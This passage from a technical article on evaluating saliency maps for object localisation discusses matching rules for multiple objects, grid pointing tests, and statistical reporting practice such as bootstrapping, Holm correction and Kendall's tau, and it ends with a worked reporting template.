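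Raising the threshold can separate objects that have merged into one region, but it also cuts off the fainter parts of each object. With a coarse map, it may not separate them. If two animals produce equally high values in neighbouring cells, bilinear enlargement leaves no dip between them, so any threshold that highlights one animal joins it to the other.

### Tree crowns and the union rule

Aerial photographs of forests are an extreme case because they contain many small, overlapping objects of one class. *Crown-CAM* (Marvasti-Zadeh, Goodsman and colleagues, 2022) explains networks that detect tree crowns. It merges all the crown boxes into one mask, because the usual method of drawing one box round the largest highlighted segment can't handle many boxes at once. It then computes two scores at a threshold of 0.4. The foreground IoU compares the highlighted region with the crown boxes, and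 the background IoU compares it with the rest of the image. A perfect map scores 100% on the foreground and 0% on the background.

They tested four methods on three detectors. The table gives the foreground IoU followed by the background IoU, in per cent.

| Detector | Crown-CAM | Score-CAM | Augmented Score-CAM | Eigen-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepForest | 29.6 / 19.8 | 25.0 / 23.4 | 25.6 / 24.9 | 14.9 / 32.3 |
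| Faster-RCNN | 26.1 / 25.1 | 21.7 / 35.0 | 23.4 / 31.3 | 5.3 / 34.6 |
| Cascade-RCNN | 42.5 / 6.2 | 25.4 / 2.7 | 33.1 / 4.8 | 12.8 / 0.8 |

Crown-CAM has the highest foreground IoU with every detector. A map can score well on background IoU just by highlighting very little. With Cascade-RCNN, Eigen-CAM has the best background score, 0.8%, but Marvasti-Zadeh and colleagues point out that this is only because it hardly highlights anything, including trees.

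The background score is most useful for photographs without trees. In these photographs, foreground IoU is zero for every map that highlights anything, whereas background IoU equals the share of the picture that the map highlights.

Marvasti-Zadeh and colleagues report that Crown-CAM improves the background score by an average of 3.3 points over Score-CAM, 9.8 over Augmented Score-CAM and 16.5 over Eigen-CAM. According to their table, the last two figures are totals over the three detectors, and the averages are 3.3 and 5.5. The printed formula divides by the sum of the two masks, although the text describes the divisor as their union. This is probably just notation, but software that added the two areas would give a perfect map a score of 50%.

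The table also lacks a trivial control, such as a map that highlights the whole picture. If crown boxes covered 35% of the picture, that map would beat Crown-CAM on two of the three detectors. In dense forest, the union rule also gives one region covering fifty trees almost the same score as fifty separate spots. These scores therefore measure whether a map highlights trees, but not whether it separates one tree from another.

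### Objects of other classes

Objects of other classes are often called distractors. Suppose an image has $n$ instances of the target class and $m$ distractors, all of the same size, and a map highlights every object equally without regard to class. Under the union rule, its CAM IoU and energy ratio are both

$$\frac{n}{n+m}$$

and if its peak is equally likely to fall on any object, this is also its expected pointing accuracy. Without distractors, a class-blind map gets a perfect score. With one target and three distractors it gets 0.25. Adding instances of the target class makes the test easier for such a map, and adding distractors makes it harder.

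Zhang and colleagues wanted to test their method on crowded scenes, where a saliency map can highlight the wrong object. In a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, the plain version of their method also highlights the zebra when the target is the elephant. The contrastive version removes most of this error by subtracting the "not an elephant" map. On VOC, it raises pointing accuracy over the plain version by 3 to 6 points on all images, depending on the network, and by 9 to 12 points on the difficult subset, where every image has a distractor. On COCO, where many images contain several classes, the gains are 8 to 10 points on all images and 9 to 12 on the difficult ones.

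The pattern is consistent with the contrastive version helping most when the image contains other objects that could be confused with the target. It doesn't prove it, because the targets in the difficult subset are also smaller. The same change raised deconvolution's score from 49.4% to 67.7% on the difficult VOC images with GoogLeNet. It didn't improve CAM's score, because CAM's "not an elephant" map is its elephant map with the sign reversed, so subtracting it leaves the peak in the same place.

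The the choice of model output can also affect how selective a map is. Wang and colleagues made Score-CAM maps for a photograph of a dog and a cat. The map for "cat" highlighted both animals when they used the raw class scores as weights, but only the cat when they used the probabilities that the network computes from those scores. The probabilities of all classes add up to 1, so a region that raises the dog score lowers the probability of "cat".

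Arras and colleagues doubt that saliency maps should always be expected to be class-selective. Training on images with one main object doesn't require a network to distinguish between objects in the same image, and the network processes the image in the same way for every class until its last layer, so they wouldn't be surprised if its maps for different classes looked alike. Class selectivity is a more reasonable requirement for networks trained to identify several classes in one image, and Zhang and colleagues retrained the output layers of their networks to do this.

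Even then, an object of another class can be real evidence for the target class, like the faucet in the map for "sink". Zhang and colleagues also trained a network on photographs with user tags, and its map for "father" mostly highlights the child, probably because photographs of a man with a child are likely to have that tag.

### Grids of images

One way to control the distractors is to build them in. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, describe and extend the grid pointing game, which comes from an earlier paper by Böhle, Fritz and Schiele. It works as follows:

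1. Choose images that the network classifies correctly with a confidence of at least 0.99.
2. Put four of them, from four different classes, into a 2 by 2 grid.
3. Make a saliency map of the whole grid for one of the classes.
4. Divide the positive saliency in that class's cell by the positive saliency in the entire grid.

The test is an energy ratio with the cell as the annotation, so despite its name it doesn't use the map's peak. Nobody has to draw a box, and the annotated area fraction is the same for every case, so a uniform map always scores 0.25. However, all saliency inside the right cell counts as correct, even on the background, so the test measures whether a map highlights the right class but not how well it follows the object's outline.

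Rao and colleagues found that much of the apparent difference between methods came from the layer at which each was applied. Gradient-based methods are usually applied at the input pixels, where they placed positive saliency almost as often outside the right cell as inside it. Two of them, Integrated Gradients and input times gradient, did about as well as Grad-CAM when applied at the final layer, where Grad-CAM normally works. On VGG11, heavily blurring the input-level maps from Integrated Gradients made them better than Grad-CAM's.

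Raw scores fall on larger grids, which have more distractors. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) reports generally poorer results on 3 by 3 grids than on 2 by 2 grids for small CIFAR10 images, and attributes this to the harder task. But the score of a uniform map also falls, from 0.25 to 0.11. After correcting for this, a method that scored 0.60 on the small grid and 0.55 on the large one would have improved slightly, from 0.47 to 0.49. So a lower score on the larger grid doesn't by itself show that a method performs badly with more objects.

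The grid has the same weakness as other localisation tests, because the network can use evidence from cells that don't contain the target object. In one grid, two dogs of different breeds sit in opposite corners. The network recognises each breed on its own, but in the grid the features of one dog affect the score for the other. A map that highlights both dogs may therefore be faithful to the network and still lose points.

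Rao and colleagues therefore built a version called DiFull, in which each cell passes through the network separately and has its own classifier. The other cells can't influence that classifier's output, so any saliency on them is an error. They also put the same class in two opposite corners. Occlusion did well, since covering a disconnected cell doesn't change the output. Grad-CAM highlighted both corners even though only one could have affected the output, and it scored lower than on the ordinary grid. It gives each feature map a single weight for the entire image, so it can't weight one of two similar objects more heavily than the other.

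Whether a map is wrong to highlight both dogs depends on the matching rule. A map that divides its saliency equally between the two corners scores 0.5 if only one cell counts as correct, and 1 under the union rule, which counts both. The union rule is right for an ordinary network, because both dogs add to the class score. DiFull is a rare case in which the researchers know that only one instance affected the score.

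### Choosing which objects are relevant

For some tasks it isn't obvious which objects the mask should include. Arras and colleagues explained a network that answers questions about computer-generated scenes with 3 to 10 objects each. Some questions are about a single object, such as what the only large ball is made of. Others compare objects or refer to their positions, and these have no single correct mask.

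Each question comes with a small program that finds the answer by filtering the objects in steps. Arras and colleagues used those steps to define four sets of objects. In one scene, the smallest set contains only the small brown sphere that the question singles out. The next set adds three other small objects that a later step returns, and the third adds a large purple cylinder that the program processed at an intermediate step. The largest set contains every object in the scene.

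The table gives the energy ratios on complex questions that the network answered correctly, excluding those that involve counting. The area is the average share of the image that each set covers across all complex questions.

| Objects that count as correct | Average number | Area | LRP | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singled out by the question | 2.0 | 5% | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
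| Plus the last set the program found | 2.5 | 6% | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| Used at any step | 4.8 | 12% | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| All objects in the scene | 6.5 | 16% | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.34 |

The scores rise because each set of objects contains the one before it, but the size of the increase varies greatly between methods. Integrated Gradients scores 0.15 lower than layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) with the smallest set and slightly higher with the largest. A researcher who counted every object as correct would conclude that the two methods are equally good.

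Using two sets on the same maps shows where the saliency went. For the simple questions, subtracting the ratio for the target object from the ratio for all objects gives the share on the wrong objects:

| Share of the saliency | Target | Other objects | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
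| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.68 |

Integrated Gradients mostly errs by highlighting the wrong objects, while Guided Backprop puts twice as much energy on the background as on other objects. The energy ratio for the target alone can't distinguish these errors.

Some of the saliency on other objects may reflect what the network did. Arras and colleagues suggest that the network is sometimes uncertain which object is the target, and the target's share for LRP does rise from 0.85 to 0.90 on answers with very high confidence. For a question about the colour of a yellow ball, the network answered "brown", apparently because it used a brown cylinder instead. Every method scored zero for the ball because of the network's mistake, not a fault in the maps. Arras and colleagues therefore score only questions that the network answered correctly.

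Relevance rank accuracy, unlike the energy ratio, can fall when more objects are included. On the simple questions, four of the eleven methods score lower for all objects than for the target alone, including SmoothGrad, which drops from 0.49 to 0.34. The average mask grows from 428 to 2,654 pixels, so the score uses about six times as many of the map's top pixels. If a map has only a few strong pixels on the objects, the rest of these top pixels are faint, and many of them are on the background.

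These results show how much the choice of objects matters, but they are only indirect evidence about the number of objects in an image. The scenes stay the same from row to row while the mask grows, so count and area change together. The tree crown scores aren't split by count, and larger grids lower the uniform map's score as well as adding distractors. Researchers could test the effect of count directly with computer-generated scenes by rendering the same target with two, five and nine other objects, keeping its visible area constant, and measuring how the score changes.

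### Removing the extra objects

Researchers often avoid the problem by leaving out images with more than one box for the target class, as Wang and colleagues did for their energy ratios. With only one box, all the matching rules agree, so the score is easy to interpret. But Wang and colleagues also claim that Score-CAM is better at locating several objects of one class, and they support this only with example images because their numerical test excluded such cases.

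*Winsor-CAM* filters by class instead. It uses only the PASCAL VOC images that contain a single class, so that it is clear what a map should highlight. This leaves 928 test images. A photograph of five sheep passes the filter, but one of a sheep and a dog doesn't. The filter therefore removes distractors from other classes, but the matching rule still matters because an image can contain several objects of the same class.

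Removing distractors favours maps that ignore the class. Marvasti-Zadeh and colleagues note that Eigen-CAM produces such maps. In the colonoscopy audit, it pointed at the polyp far more often than Grad-CAM did. When the polyp is the only thing that stands out in an image, ignoring the class doesn't lower a method's score. The same method could do much worse on a photograph of a sheep and a dog, because it would give the same map for both.

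## How to report the scores so that they can be checked

Many of the choices described so far have no single right answer. Scoring with masks measures something slightly different from scoring with boxes, and the same is true of the union rule and one-to-one assignment. Researchers can make their scores easy to check by fixing these choices in advance, stating them, and showing how far the scores move under other choices. This takes little extra work, because anyone who has saved the maps can rescore them without running the model again.

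### The steps in order

1. Save the maps as the method produces them, before any normalisation. Readers who disagree with a setting can then rescore them.
2. Write down one primary setting before scoring anything. It consists of the normalisation, the treatment of negative values, the rule for τ, the annotation type, the matching rule and the pointing margin. People who choose these after seeing the scores can easily drift towards the ones that favour their own method.
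3. Choose τ on images outside the test set, separately for each method. Peaked and flat maps need different thresholds, and a τ fitted to the test images inflates the score. Use the same type of annotation as in the test, because a τ tuned on boxes tends to be too low for masks. If there are no manual annotations to spare, good pseudo-boxes like those in *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* can replace them.
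4. Score the test images with the primary setting. Print how many maps the score covers and how many there were in total, since a method can look good by returning empty maps for the hard images.
5. Publish the mean IoU over the whole range of τ, with the chosen τ marked. This shows whether the result depends on a narrow range of thresholds.
6. Rescore with every box shrunk and widened by a stated amount, and with masks where they exist. This shows how much the result depends on how the annotators worked.
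7. Split the results by the number of objects and by annotated area, because an average over all images depends on the mix of images.
8. Put trivial controls through the same steps and include them in every table. A score means little if a blob at the image centre would get the same.
9. Report the difference between methods, and between each method and the best control, with a 95% interval. A range calculated in this way contains the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated samples.

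The reported settings should come from the code that actually ran. Choe and colleagues found two earlier methods whose code normalises differently from what their papers describe. Kuturin and colleagues found that some of their training runs had silently used a default image encoder. This made one family of image generators look seven points harder to detect than any other, and the gap nearly disappeared when they reran the test with the intended encoder.

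### Rescoring the same outputs

A curve of IoU against the threshold τ shows where one method overtakes another, so readers don't have to estimate it. In Aksoy's test on skin lesions, Grad-CAM scores higher than LIME at τ = 0.3 and lower at τ = 0.5. If Grad-CAM's score falls at a constant rate between these thresholds, LIME overtakes it at about τ = 0.4. By the same kind of estimate, LIME overtakes XRAI at about τ = 0.68.

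A benchmark for a different kind of model gives a good example of this type of check. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UHR-Micro*, tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on aerial and satellite photographs. The objects in question fill about 0.01% of the picture on average. Since a tiny box can easily miss its target by a few pixels, the score gives some credit for a near miss:

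$$\text{IoU}+w\,(1-\text{IoU})\,C\,\Lambda$$

Here $C$ falls from 1 to 0 as the centres of the predicted and annotated boxes move apart, and $\Lambda$ is 1 when their areas are equal. The weight $w$ is normally 0.5. Ni and colleagues kept all predictions fixed and recalculated the scores with $w$ between 0 and 1. The table shows two of their six systems on a task where the model has to find one object from several clues. MAP, their own method, makes a model inspect full-resolution crops before it answers.

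| System | w = 0 | w = 0.3 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.7 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.91 | 8.58 | 10.37 | 12.16 | 14.83 |
| InternVL3.5-8B with MAP | 6.50 | 8.67 | 10.11 | 11.55 | 13.71 |

Two of the systems swap places between $w = 0.3$ and $w = 0.5$, although Ni and colleagues write that the order stays the same for every $w$. The mistake doesn't affect their main claim, because both models score higher with MAP than without it at every $w$. Readers can find the mistake only because Ni and colleagues published the full table.

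They also varied the minimum score that a predicted box needs before it can count as a match. (They call this threshold τ, but it is unrelated to binarisation.) On a task with several targets per image, raising it from 0.3 to 0.7 reversed the order of the two MAP systems. The first scored 10.80 and the second 9.51 at 0.3, but at 0.7 the scores were 7.14 and 7.83. They do report this swap. Again, both systems stayed well ahead of the same models without MAP.

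A paper should also report how saliency maps score with larger and smaller boxes. Moving each side outward by 10% of the object's width or height multiplies the box's area by 1.44, and moving it inward by 10% multiplies it by 0.64. If two methods swap ranks between the larger and the smaller box, the boxes are too rough to rank them.

### How large the sampling error is

Suppose a map's peak hits the object in 60% of 200 independent images. Another 200 images of the same kind would give a somewhat different percentage. The usual approximation for the 95% interval is

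$$0.60\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.60\times0.40}{200}}=0.60\pm0.068$$

so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 67%. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many images, and an interval of plus or minus one point would take about 9,200. Splitting 200 images into groups of 20 or 30 therefore leaves very wide intervals, and each group needs its own count in the table.

This interval describes one method. To compare two methods on the same images, it is better to calculate the difference for each image, because some images are hard for every method and that shared difficulty cancels out. Take two methods that hit 120 and 110 of the 200 images. Their separate intervals overlap a lot, but this doesn't settle whether one is better. The answer depends on how often only one of them hits:

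| Only method A hits | Only method B hits | A's lead | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 images | 4 images | 5 points | 0.9 to 9.1 |
| 40 images | 30 images | 5 points | −3.2 to 13.2 |

Both rows have the same two accuracies, but only the upper row is good evidence that A is better. If a paper reports only the accuracies, readers can't tell which case applies.

### Bootstrapping over images or scenes

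IoU and the energy ratio aren't simple hits and misses, so the formula above doesn't apply to them, but the bootstrap works for any of the scores. The software draws $n$ values at random from the paired differences for the $n$ images, putting each one back after drawing it, and calculates their mean. It repeats this a few thousand times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the means.

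The method assumes that the images are independent, which near-duplicates are not. If 200 images show 100 scenes, each in two almost identical images, they hold little more information than 100 images. The interval for an accuracy of 60% should then be close to 9.6 points either way, not the 6.8 that 200 independent images would give. Drawing whole scenes, each with all its images, corrects for this.

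The 368 edited photographs used by Kuturin and colleagues show only 217 different scenes, and one group of seven photographs has nearly identical backgrounds. When they resampled scenes instead of photographs, their intervals became 4.8% to 63.7% wider. No method changed rank, but one map no longer scored clearly below the centre control on small edits. Its difference from the control was −0.082 (interval −0.147 to −0.017) when they resampled photographs and −0.074 (interval −0.150 to 0.001) when they resampled scenes, so the second interval includes zero.

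The averages changed too, because each scene now counted once, however many edits it had. The random map's pointing accuracy rose from 6.8% to 11.2%. A paper should therefore state whether it averages over images or scenes, and how it calculated the intervals.

A single image can also dominate a mean. In one deletion test, a region-based map beat occlusion by 1.36 on average, and the interval just excluded zero. But one image accounted for two thirds of the total difference, and the median difference was only 0.03. Reporting the median beside the mean is an easy way to expose such cases.

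### Beating the best control

Kuturin and colleagues accept a method only if it clearly beats the best trivial control. They calculate its advantage over that control on each image, bootstrap the mean, and require the lower end of the 95% interval to be above zero. For localisation, the control is the image centre or the edge map, whichever scores higher in that run.

Having both controls is important because either one can score higher. In a run on 100 edits, the centre had a pointing accuracy of 68.0% and the edge map 66.0%. On all 368 edits, the centre had 57.9% and the edge map 63.0%. Using the higher of two noisy scores as the baseline makes it slightly too high, but that is safer than making it too low.

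The rule works well with a split by size. The table shows how far their region ensemble scores above or below the centre control on PxAP, using their earlier detector. They fixed the size groups before the run.

| Edited share of the image | Scenes | Lead over the centre | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 4 | −0.025 | −0.074 to 0.011 |
| 1 to 5% | 71 | +0.098 | 0.026 to 0.169 |
| 5 to 15% | 113 | −0.031 | −0.087 to 0.028 |
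| 15 to 35% | 80 | −0.072 | −0.125 to −0.023 |
| Over 35% | 16 | −0.160 | −0.238 to −0.093 |

The ensemble passes in only one size group. An overall average would hide this, since over all edits the ensemble scores 0.483 and the centre 0.501. But the groups differ in more than size. Of the 101 edits in the group where the ensemble passes, 78 come from gpt-image-2, the tool whose changes most often spill outside the mask. A table split by size should therefore include what else varies with size.

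With enough images, even a lead of 0.001 would pass the rule, so the size of the lead matters as much as whether the map passes. A map may also fail only because there were too few images. The choice of control can make the rule too easy to pass. In their main deletion test, Kuturin and colleagues compare every map with the random one. One map passed with a lead of 0.045 over the random map, but the centre control led by 0.037, so the map may not be any better than that control.

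### Signed-rank tests and many comparisons

Aksoy compares methods with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which is less sensitive to extreme images than a mean. The test ranks the paired differences from smallest to largest, ignoring their signs, then adds up the ranks of the positive and negative differences separately. With differences of −0.1, +0.2, −0.3, +0.4 and +0.5, the positive sum is 2 + 4 + 5 = 11 and the negative sum is 1 + 3 = 4. Changing +0.5 to +50 would not change either sum. If neither method were better, the two sums should be about equal, and the p-value is the probability of an imbalance at least this large by chance. This test also needs independent images, so the scores of near-duplicates should first be averaged within each scene.

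Seven methods make 21 pairs. If no two methods really differed and the tests were independent, there would be a 66% chance that at least one pair had a p-value below 0.05. Aksoy corrects for this with Holm's procedure, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/21, the next with 0.05/20, and so on, and stops at the first that is too large. With three tests and p-values of 0.001, 0.030 and 0.040, the smallest passes because it is below 0.05/3. The next fails because it is above 0.05/2, so the last fails too, even though it is below 0.05.

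After this correction, XRAI still scores significantly higher than each of the other methods on AUC-IoU. SmoothGrad IG has a slightly higher mean than Grad-CAM, but a p-value of 0.156 is no good reason to rank it higher. The same goes for Blur IG and Guided IG, with a p-value of 0.075. Printing these pairs as ties would be more accurate than ranking the methods from one to seven, which suggests more certainty than the data support.

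Kuturin and colleagues don't correct their intervals for multiple comparisons, but they warn about the problem. On their earlier detector, the intervals for two of 26 comparisons with the random map excluded zero. Chance alone would produce about one such result, so they don't treat the two as real findings.

### Rank agreement between settings

Kendall's tau measures how far two rankings agree. For every pair of methods, check whether both rankings put them in the same order:

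$$\text{Kendall's tau}=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Kendall's rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones, and about 0 on average for unrelated ones. Statisticians usually write it as τ, so a paper that also has a binarisation threshold should spell out the name to avoid confusing the two.

In Aksoy's scores, for example, five of the 21 pairs of methods change order when the threshold rises from 0.3 to 0.7. LIME overtakes XRAI, SmoothGrad IG and Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM overtakes SmoothGrad IG, and Blur IG overtakes Guided IG. The other 16 pairs keep their order, so Kendall's tau is (16 − 5)/21 = 0.52. Between 0.3 and 0.5, only three pairs change order, and tau is 0.71.

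Kendall's tau alone doesn't show which swaps matter, so it is worth also listing the pairs that swap and the size of their differences. Two of the five swaps here are between Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad IG and between Blur IG and Guided IG, the pairs that Aksoy's tests couldn't separate on AUC-IoU, so they may be noise. The other three all involve LIME. Leaving LIME out raises tau to 11/15 = 0.73, which suggests that much of the disagreement comes from this one method, whose maps are nearly binary.

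Choe and colleagues compared the rankings of training settings on held-out and test images and found a Kendall's tau of about 0.93, so roughly 96% of pairs of settings kept their order. To save time on ImageNet, they searched for settings using only a tenth of the training images. The rankings from the small and full training sets had a Kendall's tau of 0.743, so about 87% of pairs kept their order. The smaller set is probably enough to find a reasonable setting, but not to choose between two that are nearly equal.

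### Do more settings make cherry-picking easier?

One objection to rescoring is that it gives researchers more results to choose from. Two normalisations, three thresholds and three annotations make 18 settings, and adding five matching rules would make 90. Someone could try them all and publish the one in which their method scores best.

Researchers can currently choose a setting after seeing the scores, and readers can't tell, because most papers report a single setting without saying when or why it was chosen. To prevent this, researchers can name one primary setting in advance, for example in a dated public file, and report the results from other settings as a range. The headline score and the main significance test use only the primary setting, so the additional results can't replace it. The same file should list the settings in the range, since leaving out inconvenient ones could make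 the range look narrower.

The range shows how much the score depends on the listed choices. Unlike a confidence interval, it wouldn't get narrower with more images. The paper should also report a range for the difference between methods, because two scores can both change a lot while the gap between them stays the same. If the difference changes sign, the paper should name the setting where that happens.

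### A full report for the example map

In the 10 by 10 example, the primary setting is max normalisation, τ = 0.2 and the tight box. The range also covers min-max normalisation, thresholds of 0.5 and 0.8, the mask, and the box widened by one pixel on every side. It leaves out the box shrunk by one pixel on every side, because that box would contain only nine pixels and the object has 18.

The control is the central square of 16 pixels. Nine of them are in the tight box and all 16 are in the widened one. Suppose eight are on the object, including those at the exact centre of the image.

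| Score | Mask | Tight box | Widened box |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM IoU, τ = 0.2 | 0.615 | **0.581** | 0.490 |
| CAM IoU, τ = 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.480 | 0.245 |
| CAM IoU, τ = 0.8 | 0.222 | 0.160 | 0.082 |
| CAM IoU of the central square | 0.308 | 0.281 | 0.327 |
| Energy ratio, max normalisation | 0.623 | **0.676** | 0.843 |
| Energy ratio, min-max normalisation | 0.821 | 0.866 | 1.000 |
| Energy ratio of the central square | 0.500 | 0.563 | 1.000 |

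The primary scores are in bold. For the same map, CAM IoU ranges from 0.082 (widened box, τ = 0.8) to 0.667 (mask, τ = 0.5), a factor of about eight. The choice of normalisation doesn't change CAM IoU here, because each of the three thresholds selects the same pixels under both normalisations.

At τ = 0.2, the map has a higher CAM IoU than the central square with all three annotations. At τ = 0.5 its CAM IoU is lower than the square's with the widened box, and at τ = 0.8 it is lower with all three. The map's energy ratio is higher than the square's with the mask and the tight box. Because the widened box contains the whole square, the map's ratio with that box is lower under max normalisation and only equal under min-max. The claim that the map scores higher than the central square therefore holds for the primary setting, but it depends on a fairly low threshold and a reasonably tight annotation.

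The table below is a template, filled in for the example. In a real test, the scores would be means over many images.

| Item | Entry for the example map |
|---|---|
| Normalisation and negative values | Divide by the maximum; no negative values |
| Rule for τ | Fixed at 0.2 before scoring; in a real test, the images used to choose it |
| Annotation | Tight box; 25% of the image |
| Matching rule | One instance, so all rules agree |
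| Pointing margin and ties | No margin; four tied peaks, all in the box |
| Maps scored | 1 of 1; empty maps would count as zero |
| CAM IoU: primary, range | 0.581, 0.082 to 0.667 |
| Energy ratio: primary, range | 0.676, 0.623 to 1.000 |
| Pointing: primary, range | Hit, hit in every setting |
| Best control (central square) | CAM IoU 0.281, energy ratio 0.563, hit |
| Lead over the control: primary, range | CAM IoU +0.300, −0.245 to +0.359; energy ratio +0.113, −0.157 to +0.321 |
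| 95% interval for the lead | None for a single image; otherwise state whether the bootstrap draws images or scenes |
| Results by object count and area | One object, 25% of the image; otherwise one row per group, with its number of images |
| Where to find the rest | Raw maps, scoring code and IoU at every τ |
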